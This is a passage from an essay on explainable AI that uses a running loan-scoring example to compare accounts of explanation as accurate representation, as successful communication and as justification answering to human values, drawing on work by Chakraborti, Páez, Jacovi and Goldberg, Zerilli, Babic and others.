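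Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the method with Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple. In the robot's model, tucking the arm also lowers the body. A person who knows none of this sees the tuck as a wasted step. The smallest explanation makes a single edit to the person's model, adding that moving requires a tucked arm. With that edit, the person would choose the same plan as the robot.

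But the person still doesn't know about lowering the body. If they later learn that moving requires it, but not that tucking the arm also lowers the body, they will think the plan is missing a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation, called monotonic, that no later correction can undo. Listing every difference between the two models would also be safe, but the list could be far too long to take in.

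The applicant faces the same danger. Suppose they also wrongly believe that the threshold is 45. Learning about the missing term is enough to make them expect the refusal, since 40 is below 45, so the smallest explanation doesn't correct their belief about the threshold. They then calculate that an income of 50 would be enough, raise their income to 50, score 45, and are refused again. An explanation that removes someone's surprise may therefore leave out what they need to know in order to act.

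The method of Chakraborti and colleagues also makes the large assumptions that the program has the person's model, in the same formal language as its own, and that the person can reason about plans as well as the program can. In a later survey, *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2020) add that there may be several smallest explanations, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. For machine learning, the bigger obstacle is the program's own model. Anyone can see which term in the loan formula is missing from the applicant's version, but a large network has no list of readable terms to compare with what the applicant believes.

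### Understanding instead of true explanation

Philosophers of science usually require an explanation to be true. Páez argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that nobody can meet this condition for an opaque model, because people cannot trace its successes and failures to particular causes in its inner layers. He concludes that researchers should aim at understanding, which can rest partly on falsehoods. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the position of the tunnels, which makes the subway system easier to grasp, but it must show the right lines, stations and intersections. The philosopher Catherine Elgin calls such representations "true enough". A small decision tree that imitates an opaque model could be true enough for a doctor.

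This resembles Fleisher's defence of idealised explanations, but Páez wants to drop the word "explanation" and adds successful use as a test for what should replace it. A student who has heard that carbon dioxide causes global warming can correctly say why the planet is warming without understanding it. A student who understands can also work out what would happen if emissions stopped. People similarly show that they understand a model when they can predict its outputs in new cases, change them in a desired direction, repair the model or game it. Other people can observe all of this, so merely feeling that one understands doesn't count.

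Páez's test requires more accuracy for some uses than for others. The simplified loan formula, 75 − 25m − 10r, gives some wrong scores, but at an income of 45 it gives the right decision for every combination of tenancy and missed payments. An applicant with that income would therefore pass the test with this formula if they only wanted to predict approvals, but not if they wanted to know how the lender treats tenants with a clean record. For this reason, Páez requires that the limits of a simplified model be made clear.

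The premise that truth is unattainable is too strong. Páez argues in a later chapter that nobody can verify a network's weights, and that many different settings of the weights would predict equally well. But anyone with the model file can read the weights, and they are no less certain because others would predict equally well. The work on curve detectors shows that people can sometimes describe what a group of weights does. Páez's practical argument still works with the weaker claim that nobody yet has such a description for most of what large networks do, because doctors and loan officers can't wait for one.

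Páez also does not think that satisfying users is enough to make an explanation acceptable. Páez has argued that the pragmatic theories of van Fraassen and Achinstein lack objectivity, and rejects methods that only report how outputs vary with inputs, because relying on them means trusting the model like an oracle. Like Buijsman, Páez finds single counterfactuals too limited, and prefers a simplified model of the whole system that lets people see how the system's parts depend on one another.

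### The harm of not being able to make sense of a decision

A person who cannot understand a decision may suffer from not understanding it, in addition to any harm from the decision itself. In *Hidden Risks*, Rebera, Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) define hermeneutic harm as the emotional or psychological pain of being unable, for a long time, to make sense of something in one's life. According to the psychological research they draw on, people compare their understanding of an event with their general expectations of how things go. When the two conflict, people reinterpret the event or revise their expectations until they fit. Hermeneutic harm arises when neither resolves the conflict.

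In two of their invented cases, Rebera and colleagues describe a business owner whose strong loan application fails. In one, an AI system makes the decision, and the bank sends her a huge data file that she doesn't know how to open. The bank's IT team then shows her many of the factors and some of the weightings, but can't say how particular parts of her application affected the result. In the other, a bank manager invites her in, goes through the details, answers her objections and suggests other forms of credit. She may still think the bank's criteria are wrong, but she can make sense of what happened. Rebera and colleagues attribute this partly to how the manager treats her, since taking trouble over an explanation shows respect.

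Invented cases can show that such harm is possible, but not how common or severe it is. They also give the communication conception a moral argument that doesn't depend on the applicant using the explanation. But Rebera and colleagues also hold that the truth of an account is of secondary importance for making sense of an event, if the account is coherent and fits the person's expectations. They add that a wildly untrue account is less likely to fit. However, a mildly untrue one, like the invented story about employment stability, might fit very well.

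### The convincing false story

The main objection to the communication conception is that if an explanation succeeds when the listener is satisfied, a good liar explains very well. A satisfying explanation can also mislead without anyone intending to lie. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems that put effective communication ahead of technical transparency, as a complement to existing methods. In its example, a hospital's AI system recommends a lower dose of a patient's medication. A feature attribution gives +0.12 for age, −0.08 for recent blood pressure readings and +0.15 for kidney tests. The preferred alternative is a friendly sentence that recommends the lower dose because the blood pressure readings have been good and the kidneys show some decline.

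If the signs are read in the usual way, the blood pressure readings counted against the lower dose, yet the sentence lists them as the first reason for it. The sentence also leaves out age, which counted for almost as much as the kidney tests. A nurse would probably find the sentence far clearer than the numbers, but could not tell from it that anything was wrong.

Defenders can reply that communication has its own requirements for truth. Grice's first rule forbids saying what one believes to be false, Achinstein requires a correct answer, and model reconciliation allows only edits that agree with the system's model. The conception also requires the listener to understand, which takes more than being satisfied, at least on Páez's test. An applicant who believes the story about employment stability will wrongly predict that a steady job would have helped.

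This rules out the invented story but not a misleading selection of truths, such as advice to earn more that doesn't mention the tenancy. That omission breaks Grice's rules, since a cooperative speaker doesn't withhold what the listener needs, but a program that checks each statement against the model wouldn't detect it.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that a faithful explanation must also match what readers assume about how it was produced. They study programs that classify a text in two steps. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor then classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted such highlights as faithful because the predictor sees nothing else. A reader naturally assumes that the selector picked out informative words and that the predictor weighed them. But nothing in training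 stops the selector from classifying the text itself and encoding its answer in the highlighting, for example by highlighting the beginning of every positive review and the end of every negative one. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether it could happen, they trained another classifier on the pattern of highlighting with the words removed. For one system on film reviews, this classifier was 69 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The pattern therefore carried information about the answer, though the test doesn't prove that the predictor used it.

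Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people explain behaviour, including that of software, in two ways at once. They trace the chain of events that led to it (causal attribution) and read an intention into it (social attribution). Jacovi and Goldberg therefore require that an explanation be faithful and that the model behave as people would naturally take the explanation to mean. They call such explanations "human-aligned", meaning aligned with readers' expectations rather than with moral values. They reject the easier course of making explanations plausible, because the person asking wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right.

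Jacovi and Goldberg also propose a remedy, in which the predictor first classifies the whole text, the selector then picks out some words, and the program checks that those words alone lead to the same answer. Readers can then safely take the highlight as evidence for a decision already made, but it is still only part of the evidence. They imagine a reviewer who is "disappointed" that a film about Iran is so short, and a model that classifies the review as negative because of the word "Iran". If "disappointed" alone also produces a negative answer, a highlight on that word passes the check, and the reader learns nothing about the effect of "Iran" on the model.

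In the loan example, their demand rules out an explanation that a truth constraint would allow. "Your missed payment lost you 25 points" is correct for our applicant, but most people would assume that everyone loses 25 points for a missed payment. To match that natural reading, the lender has to add "because you rent" or deduct the same number of points from everyone. But natural readings vary with the reader and the task, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, and people could misread a letter in endless ways. To find out whether its explanations meet the standard, a lender has to ask applicants what they took the letter to mean, because it cannot learn this by studying its model.

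### What successful communication entitles people to do

Understanding a model most directly entitles a person to predict what it will do and plan accordingly. On Páez's test, they are entitled to do this only for uses they have shown they can manage, and developers seldom check whether they can. Páez cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations included a user study.

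Supporters also claim that explanations entitle people to calibrated reliance, which means relying on a model's output only as much as is warranted. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, treat explanations as a means of learning, and warn that people are drawn to simple ones that take little effort. These can make people feel they understand without having learned, and so lead to unwarranted trust. They prefer explanations that make people think further, and suggest that plainly stating a model's limitations may sometimes help more than describing its algorithm. Páez points out that trust also depends on people's goals, resources and aversion to risk, so two doctors with the same understanding of a model might reasonably rely on it to different degrees.

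The claim about cooperation is most convincing where both sides want the same thing. A person who knows why the Fetch robot tucks in its arm won't tip it over by skipping that step. Grice likewise assumes in his rules that speakers share a purpose. A lender and a refused applicant share one only in part, since the lender may prefer whichever explanation ends the correspondence soonest. Model reconciliation also normally treats the person's model as the one that needs correcting, although Chakraborti and colleagues mention that the person might negotiate a change to the robot's model instead. Once our applicant learns about the missing term, they can predict the refusal perfectly, but they still have no reason to accept that renting should make a missed payment count for more.

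## Arguments that an explanation must answer to human values

An applicant who asks "why should it matter that I rent?" wants a justification, which a correct description of the lender's formula, or a clear conversation about it, may not provide. Supporters of the alignment conception think an explanation should provide one, but they disagree about how. Some want an explanation to state reasons, so that people can judge the decision. Others want it to show that the decision is right, whatever calculation produced it. On a more demanding view, explanation is a negotiation in which the lender may have to change the formula or the applicant may come to see the penalty for renting as fair.

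### Reasons that let people judge a decision

*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (Zerilli 2022) starts from how people explain their own decisions. A council that bans tall buildings could say that its members want to protect local recreation areas and believe the ban will do so. This would be easier than publishing scans of the members' brains during the vote, and more useful, because residents can judge the ban from it.

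The philosopher Daniel Dennett accounted for the success of such explanations by describing three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to it. From the design stance, one relies on what its parts are for, as when reading a diagram of a chainsaw. From the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent and works out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires. A good chess player can predict a chess program's move by assuming that it wants to win, ranking the 20 or 30 legal moves, and expecting one of the best four, whereas following the electrons in the computer would be impractical.

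Zerilli applies the intentional stance to machine learning. A model's "beliefs" are the facts entered about a case and the generalisations it learned in training, and its "desire" is to do its job, such as giving prisoners risk scores. Zerilli uses "beliefs" for whatever serves the same role in predicting a model as beliefs do in predicting a person, without claiming that models literally have them.

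The hard part is finding the generalisations a model relies on. "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes a model that told wolves from huskies. Most of the wolves in its training pictures had snow behind them, and LIME revealed that the model was relying on the snow. In Dennett's terms, the model believed that snow indicates a wolf. A person can see that this is a bad reason without knowing the model's weights.

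On this account, an explanation has to be short enough to grasp and accurate enough to predict the model's outputs for new cases. Predicting them tests whether the cited reason really affected the output. Zerilli asks only that the explanation be as accurate as the reasons human officials give for their own decisions. For our loan, "the program treats a missed payment as a worse sign in a tenant than in an owner" would meet this standard. Someone who knows about lending could then judge whether that is prudent or fair. The explanation doesn't settle that question by itself, and Zerilli says it only "purports" to justify the decision.

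Zerilli accepts that people sometimes need to know more, for example to repair a fault or make sense of a baffling correlation. In data on pneumonia patients, those with asthma were unusually likely to survive, probably because hospitals treated them more aggressively. A doctor who knew only that a model used asthma as a sign of likely survival would not know how to interpret the correlation.

In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum and colleagues (2022) connect responsibility with reasons by proposing that a human stay in the loop and receive reason explanations for the system's recommendations. This may help ensure meaningful human control. For example, a loan officer who sees only "refuse" can accept or overrule the recommendation but can't assess the reasons for it.

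Zerilli also argues from parity that a machine doing an official's job should meet the standard we set for officials, whose brains are no easier to read than a neural network. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* replies that people who give reasons then regulate themselves by them. Suppose a loan officer tells our applicant that a tenant with one missed payment needs an income of 53,000. The officer now has a reason to approve the next such tenant who earns 54,000, and colleagues can complain if the officer doesn't. A separate program that writes explanations of a model has no such effect on the model. The lender can partly make up for this by checking whether each explanation holds for later applicants, a check that Zerilli's demand for accurate predictions already requires.

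### Showing that a decision is right

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, think that people who ask for an explanation often want a justification. They call a decision justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how it distributes benefits and harms. They rely on a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of an act whether or not they moved anybody.

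In their example, John suspects that he has a blood-borne disease and donates blood because the donation service will test it. That is his motivating reason, and it explains why he donated. But his doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk, so on balance the normative reasons were against donating.

Babic and colleagues share the view that post hoc methods such as LIME only rationalise a model's decisions. They argue that such methods are supposed to provide motivating reasons but don't, and that normative reasons are available without examining the model's internals. They compare this to an American appeal court, where the judge typically reviews whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not whether the trial judge, say, as a former prosecutor, was really moved by a fondness for the police. They also point out that people trust paracetamol, although nobody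 fully understands how it works, because they trust the institutions that test and approve drugs. They conclude that a reliable and justifiable model can deserve trust even if nobody can explain it.

Babic and colleagues illustrate justification with Tom, a patient whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A list of feature attributions wouldn't tell him whether his place is fair. A justification would compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of healthy life with those of other patients, and it might rule out any use of race. Suppose that 50 white patients in their fifties and in poor health fill the first 50 places, while 50 healthy black patients in their twenties, including Tom, fill the rest. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify that order, though someone might try to if a coin toss had produced it. They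 don't think that software should write justifications, at least for now, because facts about what people prefer can't settle what is right.

A lender could justify refusing our applicant without mentioning the score of 40, by arguing that lending to someone with this income and payment record is imprudent and that lenders may fairly refuse imprudent loans. Unlike an explanation that meets Zerilli's test, this justification could be a good argument even if the formula had refused the applicant for another reason.

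### How values enter the explanation

Values can also determine what kind of explanation a situation calls for, as Sullivan (2022) argues in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*. Sullivan compares COMPAS, a program American courts have used to predict reoffending, with an imaginary program that predicts cancer. Both might use a person's zip code, which would predict arrests because of how the police work in the area, and cancer because of an old toxic waste site.

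Two explanations can cite the same sort of statistical pattern, and only considerations of justice make one of them inadequate. A doctor can adequately explain why a patient should have extra screening by citing the patient's zip code. If a judge cites a prisoner's zip code to deny parole, the explanation is inadequate because the prisoner can object that the decision should depend on what they would do, not on what people like them do. A doctor may even choose a treatment because it worked for the patient's identical twin, but a judge may not sentence someone for what their twin did.

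Sullivan adds that people's circumstances affect how much they need to know. A housing website tells two users, Thijs and Zoe, that it chose some listings because "users like you" viewed them. Thijs has months to find a home and isn't in a group that such websites tend to treat unfairly. Zoe needs a home soon and has reason to worry about bias, so she doesn't understand her recommendations until she knows whether "like you" refers to her nationality. Our applicant's situation is more like Zoe's. Lenders have long relied on how groups of borrowers behave, but a tenant who is refused can still object to being judged by other tenants' defaults.

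*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* turns this concern into a framework. Its author, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, describes Nora, a competent candidate whose job application a program rejects, and distinguishes six kinds of explanation for the rejection. Each depends on assumptions that involve values, and different people are well placed to question them. The loan has equivalents of all six:

| Kind of explanation | What it could be for the loan | A choice that someone could challenge |
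|---|---|---|
| Representational | The lender describes people by income, missed payments and tenancy | Leaving out savings |
| Training data | The formula comes from records of past loans | Learning only from people who got a loan |
| Mathematical | The lender chose the numbers that best fitted those records | Letting statistical fit settle who gets a loan |
| Correlational | Tenants with missed payments defaulted more often | Treating the correlation as a cause |
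| Causal | Changing "tenant" to "owner" adds 10 points | Assuming that tenancy could change on its own |
| Example-based | A neighbour with the same income and record owns a home and got a loan | Picking that neighbour for the comparison |

Ethicists and social scientists may raise these challenges, as may engineers and the people subject to the decisions. Some challenges concern whether decisions should be based on statistics at all. Kasirzadeh recalls a 96-year-old man charged with speeding in a school zone. He told the court he was driving his ill son to the doctor, and the judge called him "a good man" and dismissed the case. It is hard to imagine which input to a model would have captured the judge's reason for dismissing it.

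Kasirzadeh also holds that a true explanation can be unacceptable. If the program rejected Nora because she is a woman, Kasirzadeh argues, that is not a good explanation even if Nora understands it, because the program should not have used her gender. This seems to confuse explaining the decision with justifying it. Nora's gender does not justify the rejection, but learning that it was the reason may be the most useful thing she could learn, since it gives her grounds to contest the decision. The values should apply to the decision that the explanation reveals, because rejecting true explanations as unacceptable would mainly protect employers with something to hide.

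### Negotiating over the tenancy term

Baber, McCormick and Apperly (2022), in *A Human-Centred Process Model for Explainable AI*, describe explaining as a process in which two parties reach agreement, with room for "negotiation and dispute". Each party has a situation model (the features they attend to) and a view of relevance (why those features matter). Either party can try to persuade the other on both.

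In the loan example, the lender might point to the missed payment, and the applicant might dispute the situation by replying that the bank had lost the transfer. If the lender then says why tenancy counts, the applicant can argue that something else matters more, or ask what would happen if they owned a home. According to Baber and colleagues, AI systems give people few ways to make such challenges. They discuss one display for loan decisions that lists which lending rules an application met or broke. The display is clear and concise, but it isn't apparent that a user could find out what would happen if the applicant changed something.

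Baber and colleagues mainly want the two parties to understand each other. Under the alignment conception, a good challenge can also change the model, and the dispute over the tenancy term could end in several ways.

The lender might defend the term with records showing that, among borrowers with one missed payment, 12 per cent of tenants defaulted but only 6 per cent of owners. The applicant could ask whether the gap disappears among tenants with savings, or argue that it is unfair to judge one tenant by other tenants' defaults. If neither side gives way, the applicant still has no loan but at least knows the lender's argument.

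The lender might instead drop the term, so that each missed payment lowers anyone's score by 15 points. Our applicant then scores 50, which is enough for approval. Every other tenant with a missed payment also loses 10 fewer points for each one, so the lender will probably approve some of them too.

Or the lender might persuade the applicant that the term is fair. An owner who has trouble repaying can sell the house or borrow against it, and most tenants have no similar asset. The applicant may never have thought of that, and may decide that a careful lender is right to take it into account.

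Both sides could also change their positions. The applicant might accept that having something to fall back on matters, and reply that their savings serve the same purpose. The lender could then redefine r as 1 for people who have neither a house nor enough savings, and 0 for everyone else. The applicant would score 50 under a rule that neither side had in mind at the start.

They could reach this agreement only because both knew what the term −10mr does, so the negotiation depends on a faithful description of the formula. It also depends on people being willing to disagree. In a road traffic control experiment by Morar and Baber (2017), users compared their own answers with those of a computer that was sometimes wrong, and they often assumed that their job was to confirm the computer's answer.

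### Whether models have reasons

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) raises a basic objection to explanations in terms of a model's reasons, and names Zerilli and Baum et al. as defenders of the idea. There are two main families of views about what it means to explain a decision by someone's reasons, and Graff argues that neither fits black-box models.

On causal or dispositional views, a reason is a state of the decision-maker that produces the decision or disposes them towards it. But such a state is a motivating reason only if it also involves a normative attitude, such as taking some fact to count in favour of refusing. Graff finds it unclear how the internal states of a black-box model could give rise to such an attitude. The difficulty is easy to see even in the loan formula, which isn't a black box. The term −10mr lowers a score, but the arithmetic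 doesn't involve taking renting to count against anyone.

On interpretative views, giving someone's reason for a decision means showing what made it seem good from their perspective. Whoever offers such an explanation must be able to accurately answer further questions about why the decision seemed right to the decision-maker, and must assume that the decision-maker has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. For example, if a loan officer refuses loans to tenants, we can ask what the officer has against renting, and may learn that the officer worries about losing the lender's money. Graff argues that black-box models, and the methods for explaining them, don't meet these conditions.

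Graff concludes that it is better to regard the outputs of explanation methods as, for example, causal explanations, and that talk of reasons may create false expectations and lead people to rely on models too much. Freitag draws a distinction in *Reasons and 'because'* that suggests how this could happen. "We refused you because you rent" can state a fact that explains the refusal, or it can express the speaker's own reason for refusing. A lender that copies the sentence from an explanation method has evidence only for the first meaning, but the applicant may well take the second and suppose that somebody counted their tenancy against them.

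Zerilli can reply that the intentional stance requires only better predictions, not literal beliefs. But "snow in the picture made the answer 'wolf' more likely" gives the same predictions and exposes the same fault without mentioning beliefs. Zerilli allows that explanations that don't mention beliefs or desires will do if they are equally brief and predictive. The useful part of the proposal can therefore be kept as a short causal statement that people can compare with their own standards, though such a statement doesn't report the model's reasons.

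The case for justifiability is unaffected, because it concerns reasons in favour of a decision, which people can state and assess whether or not the model has reasons of its own. The case for negotiation is also unaffected, because the lender and the applicant exchange the reasons, not the model. Language models are a harder case, because they can answer questions in fluent prose about why a decision seemed right. For them, the pressing part of Graff's test is whether the answers are accurate, and developers can train a model's stated reasoning to meet a norm without making it accurate.

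### A good justification for a decision made another way

Justifiability avoids Graff's objection because it does not require any link between the justification and what caused the decision. This is also its main weakness, since a lender could offer the argument about prudence even if its program had rejected our applicant over the spelling of their surname.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that explainable AI can provide public reasons that justify an opaque system's outputs. Peters adds that some uncertainty is inevitable even in science done entirely by people, so uncertainty about what caused an output need not be disqualifying. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (2021) argues instead that explanation methods describe what a model does, such as which features it weights heavily, but don't offer good reasons for the outcome. The disagreement is smaller than it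 seems, because a description can support a justification. For example, "Your missed payment counted most" doesn't justify a loan refusal by itself, but it can help to justify one if someone adds that lenders may fairly count missed payments.

Babic and colleagues would reply that the link matters less than people think. Someone subject to a decision can fairly demand only that it meet the right standard, and it can do so regardless of how the model reached it. This is plausible for a single case. If Tom's medical condition really puts him in 57th place, he loses nothing when an algorithm puts him there for a bad reason.

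The reply is weaker for a rule that applies to many people. Suppose the lender writes to our applicant, "An income of 45,000 is too low for someone with a missed payment." That rule would be reasonable, but it isn't the lender's policy, under which an owner with one missed payment needs an income of only 43,000 and a tenant needs 53,000.

Auditors could look for this without inspecting the model, by checking whether the lender applies its stated justifications consistently. They would soon find the neighbour who has the same income and payment record but owns a home. But among people with one missed payment, tenancy changes the decision only for incomes between 43,000 and 53,000. If nobody in that group with an income in that range had applied yet, the auditors would find nothing wrong unless they read the formula.

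Two examples from Babic and colleagues support the same conclusion. They imagine an otherwise fair algorithm for allocating organs that reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. They argue that transparency doesn't guarantee trust, because people who learned about the car would trust the algorithm less. But those people would be right to trust it less, and they would know this because they had learned how the algorithm worked. Babic and colleagues also grant that an appeal court would be interested in evidence that the trial judge had accepted a bribe. The causes of a decision matter when they suggest that the next decision won't meet the standard. A lender that justifies its refusals therefore also needs evidence that its formula follows the justification.

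### Whose values

Tenants, home-owners, regulators and the lender's shareholders may all judge the tenancy term differently, so "human values" may not be a single standard. Kasirzadeh includes many of these people in the discussion but gives no rule for settling their disagreements. Babic and colleagues reject a simple vote, since slavery would have been wrong even if everyone had approved of it. They favour reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their moral principles and their intuitions about cases until the two fit together, but they leave open how to balance competing moral theories.

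Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* makes a political argument about explanations of government decisions. Officials set up public systems in citizens' name, so citizens are more than subjects of these systems and need explanations that help them hold officials to account. Pamuk argues that the usual kinds of explanation don't do this.

A counterfactual explanation helps people get what they want, but it also gives the state more power over them. If a child protection system told parents what they had to change to get their child back, they would have little choice but to obey, even if the advice made no sense to them. Publishing technical details creates a different dependence. Most citizens and many officials need experts to interpret the details, and those experts often work for the companies that built the system.

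Pamuk wants officials to give a system-level justification. It would cover what the system is for, why it is designed to optimise a particular measure of success, how well its training served that goal, and who gains and loses from its use. In March 2025 the US State Department announced "Catch and Revoke", a policy of using AI to search foreign students' social media posts for support for terrorist groups and revoking the visas of the students identified. Students might learn from a counterfactual explanation which phrases to avoid, but a system-level justification would have to cover how the department defined support for terrorism, whether the training data concentrated on certain groups, and how the department weighed wrongly revoking a visa against missing a sympathiser.

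Pamuk's most encouraging case is the formula that the British government used to assign A-level grades when the Covid-19 pandemic stopped the exams. It was not a machine learning model. Almost 40 per cent of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools did worst. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep grades in line with past averages. Pamuk argues that this explanation let the public trace the results to particular choices. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant resigned. It is hard to tell how much the explanation contributed, because students could also see that their grades were lower than they expected, but the case suggests that people can make good use of a justification by rejecting it.

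Transparency alone worked less well in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which was unusually open about a program that scores the risk to children in families reported to the authorities. Researchers used the information to study whether the program is biased, and reached conflicting conclusions. According to Pamuk, officials never publicly justified the value judgements in the program's design to the families most affected.

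Pamuk argues that the standards themselves should come from political argument. Some philosophers would instead test an algorithm against values that nobody could reasonably reject, but Pamuk objects that this makes citizens passive recipients of justifications. A majority may, however, accept something unfair. If most voters own their homes, they may see nothing wrong with a penalty for tenants. Pamuk expects courts to keep protecting people's rights, but not every unfair penalty violates a right. The argument also applies less directly to a private lender, which doesn't act in the applicant's name, but a government that regulates lenders could require them to justify their formulas to the public.

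### What these explanations entitle people to do

Supporters claim, among other things, that a justification can give people grounds to accept a decision. An applicant who hears a good reason for the tenancy term can reasonably accept the refusal as fair, even if it is unwelcome, provided that the formula really follows that reason. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that people can also use justifications as "a sort of opiate for the masses", to placate them and suppress criticism. They think the better reasons to demand justifications are that they expose the powerful to scrutiny, make decision-makers stop and think, and show respect to the people affected.

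They would not require a justification for every automated decision. Nobody needs one for each trade that a financial algorithm makes, but a patient refused scarce medical care may have a right to one. In cases between these, people might have to apply for one. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No Right to an Explanation*, similarly argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted.

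To challenge a decision, the applicant needs both a fact, here that renting lowered their score by 10 points, and a standard, perhaps that people with the same payment record deserve the same treatment. A purely causal explanation supplies only the fact. A justification that isn't based on how the model works omits that fact and offers a standard that the formula may not follow. Even an applicant who has both may not succeed unless the law or the lender's own procedures require someone to respond.

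The most ambitious licence is to revise the rule. A successful challenge entitles the applicant to a better rule, but that rule may not get them the loan. The lender could end the unequal treatment by taking 20 points from everyone for each missed payment. The applicant would then score 45 and still be refused. The neighbour who owns a home would drop from 50 to 45 and lose a loan because of a negotiation in which they had no say.

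## Arguments that the three conceptions are compatible

Our applicant may want a correct account of the lender's formula, help understanding it and a defence of the penalty for tenants, and can consistently want all three. The three conceptions may therefore answer different questions, and seem to compete only because people use the word "explanation" for all of them.

### Four kinds of explanation for one refusal

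Yiheng Yao takes this view in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*. Yao treats causes as things people can manipulate, and so sorts explanations by the intervention they support:

| Kind | Example for the loan | What it helps people change |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | For this applicant, the term −10mr took away 10 points | A particular output |
| Expectation | Nobody's score falls when their income rises | The design of the model |
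| Explication | "A missed payment counts for more because you rent" | What the applicant understands |
| Role | Why the lender uses a formula at all, and who can overrule it | The people and rules around the model |

Diagnostic and expectation explanations fit the representation conception, and explications fit the communication conception. Role explanations come closest to the alignment conception, but they justify using a model in general and may not answer an objection to one of the model's terms.

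Yao gives none of the four kinds primacy. To find out whether someone was entitled to prescribe a drug, we check whether they are a doctor. If the drug was the wrong one, we need to know whether the doctor made an error or used a faulty test. But accuracy still has a special position, because Yao holds that explications must rest on accurate diagnostics. Diagnostics don't have to rest on explications, since a diagnostic that only engineers understand can still help them repair a model.

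Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, give further reason to distinguish the purposes an explanation can serve. They separate justifying the use of a model from helping someone get a better decision next time (recourse) and from giving someone enough information to demand that a past decision be revoked (contestability). Suppose our applicant never missed a payment and the lender's record is wrong. "You would have passed with an income of 53" is good recourse, but gives the applicant no reason to check the record. Huang and Grote suggest letting people try a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. If our applicant entered the facts as they knew them, the model would approve the application, and the applicant could infer that the lender had some of the facts wrong.

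### True enough and simple enough to grasp

A pluralist needs some limits, or any account that pleases somebody would count as another kind of explanation. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, describes two threats to the objectivity of explanations. An explanation's success may depend entirely on the listener, even on their mood, and the explanation may not be true. Räz thinks an explanation must be both graspable and grounded in fact, and that these requirements are in tension. The whole history of a model would be far too long to take in, and any simplification makes it less true.

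An explanation can depend on the listener in some ways without harm. Our applicant can choose whether to be compared with the neighbour who owns a home or the colleague who has never missed a payment, but the formula then determines the answer. Simplifying without harm is harder. The simplified formula 75 − 25m − 10r misleads an applicant who doesn't know where it goes wrong, but a full list of its errors may overwhelm them, which the simplification was supposed to prevent. Räz suggests that an expert could guide each person through the differences that matter for their goals, though this costs much more than a standard letter. At the very least, Räz wants people to label simplifications, but warns that the labels often disappear when others reuse the work.

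Räz hopes pluralists can eventually list a limited number of reasonable requests for explanation, with a limited number of acceptable answers to each. Nobody has yet drawn up such a list.

### Four paradigms

People who build explanation methods may also disagree about what there is to explain. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) sorts methods into four paradigms by whether their inventors assumed that explanations exist and that people can know them. Logical positivists assume explanations exist outside anyone's mind and people can know them completely. Contemporary realists agree that explanations exist outside the mind, but think people can study them only from some standpoint or for some task. Interpretivists think explanations exist only in human minds, so a good one fits human understanding. Postmodernists recognise only relations,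 such as the difference between two inputs.

Four methods for image classifiers show that a small technical change can alter the assumption. All four produce heatmaps of the pixels that mattered and build on gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly.

| Method | Technical step | Assumption about explanations | Paradigm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Calculate the gradient for each pixel | They exist, and calculus reveals them | Logical positivist |
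| Grad-CAM | Weight the gradients by the importance of the network's internal activity maps | They exist, and a good method locates the object in the picture | Contemporary realist |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Rescale the contributions so that they add up to roughly the output | People define what an explanation is and judge the heatmap by eye | Interpretivist |
| Integrated gradients | Add up gradients on the way from a reference image to the real one | An input has an explanation only relative to a reference | Postmodernist |

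Three of these steps have counterparts in the loan formula, if we treat tenancy as varying continuously from 0 to 1. For our applicant, the gradient is −15 − 10r = −25 for missed payments and −10m = −10 for renting. If these were contributions, the score would be 20 + 45 − 25 − 10 = 30. The actual score is 40; the gradients count the joint effect twice. A method that requires contributions to add up to the score, as LRP does, must therefore assign different values.

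Integrated gradients split the joint effect by averaging the gradient for each input along the path from a reference applicant to the real one, then multiplying by the change in that input. If the reference is an owner with no income and no missed payments, m and r rise together from 0 to 1. When both equal t, the gradients for m and r are −15 − 10t and −10t, so their contributions are −20 and −5. With the neighbour as the reference, the missed payment contributes 0 and renting contributes −10. With the colleague as the reference, the missed payment contributes −25 and renting contributes 0.

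The label "postmodernist" seems too dramatic for this. The reference determines which question the method answers, but each answer is a fact about the formula, so this is the harmless kind of dependence that Räz allows.

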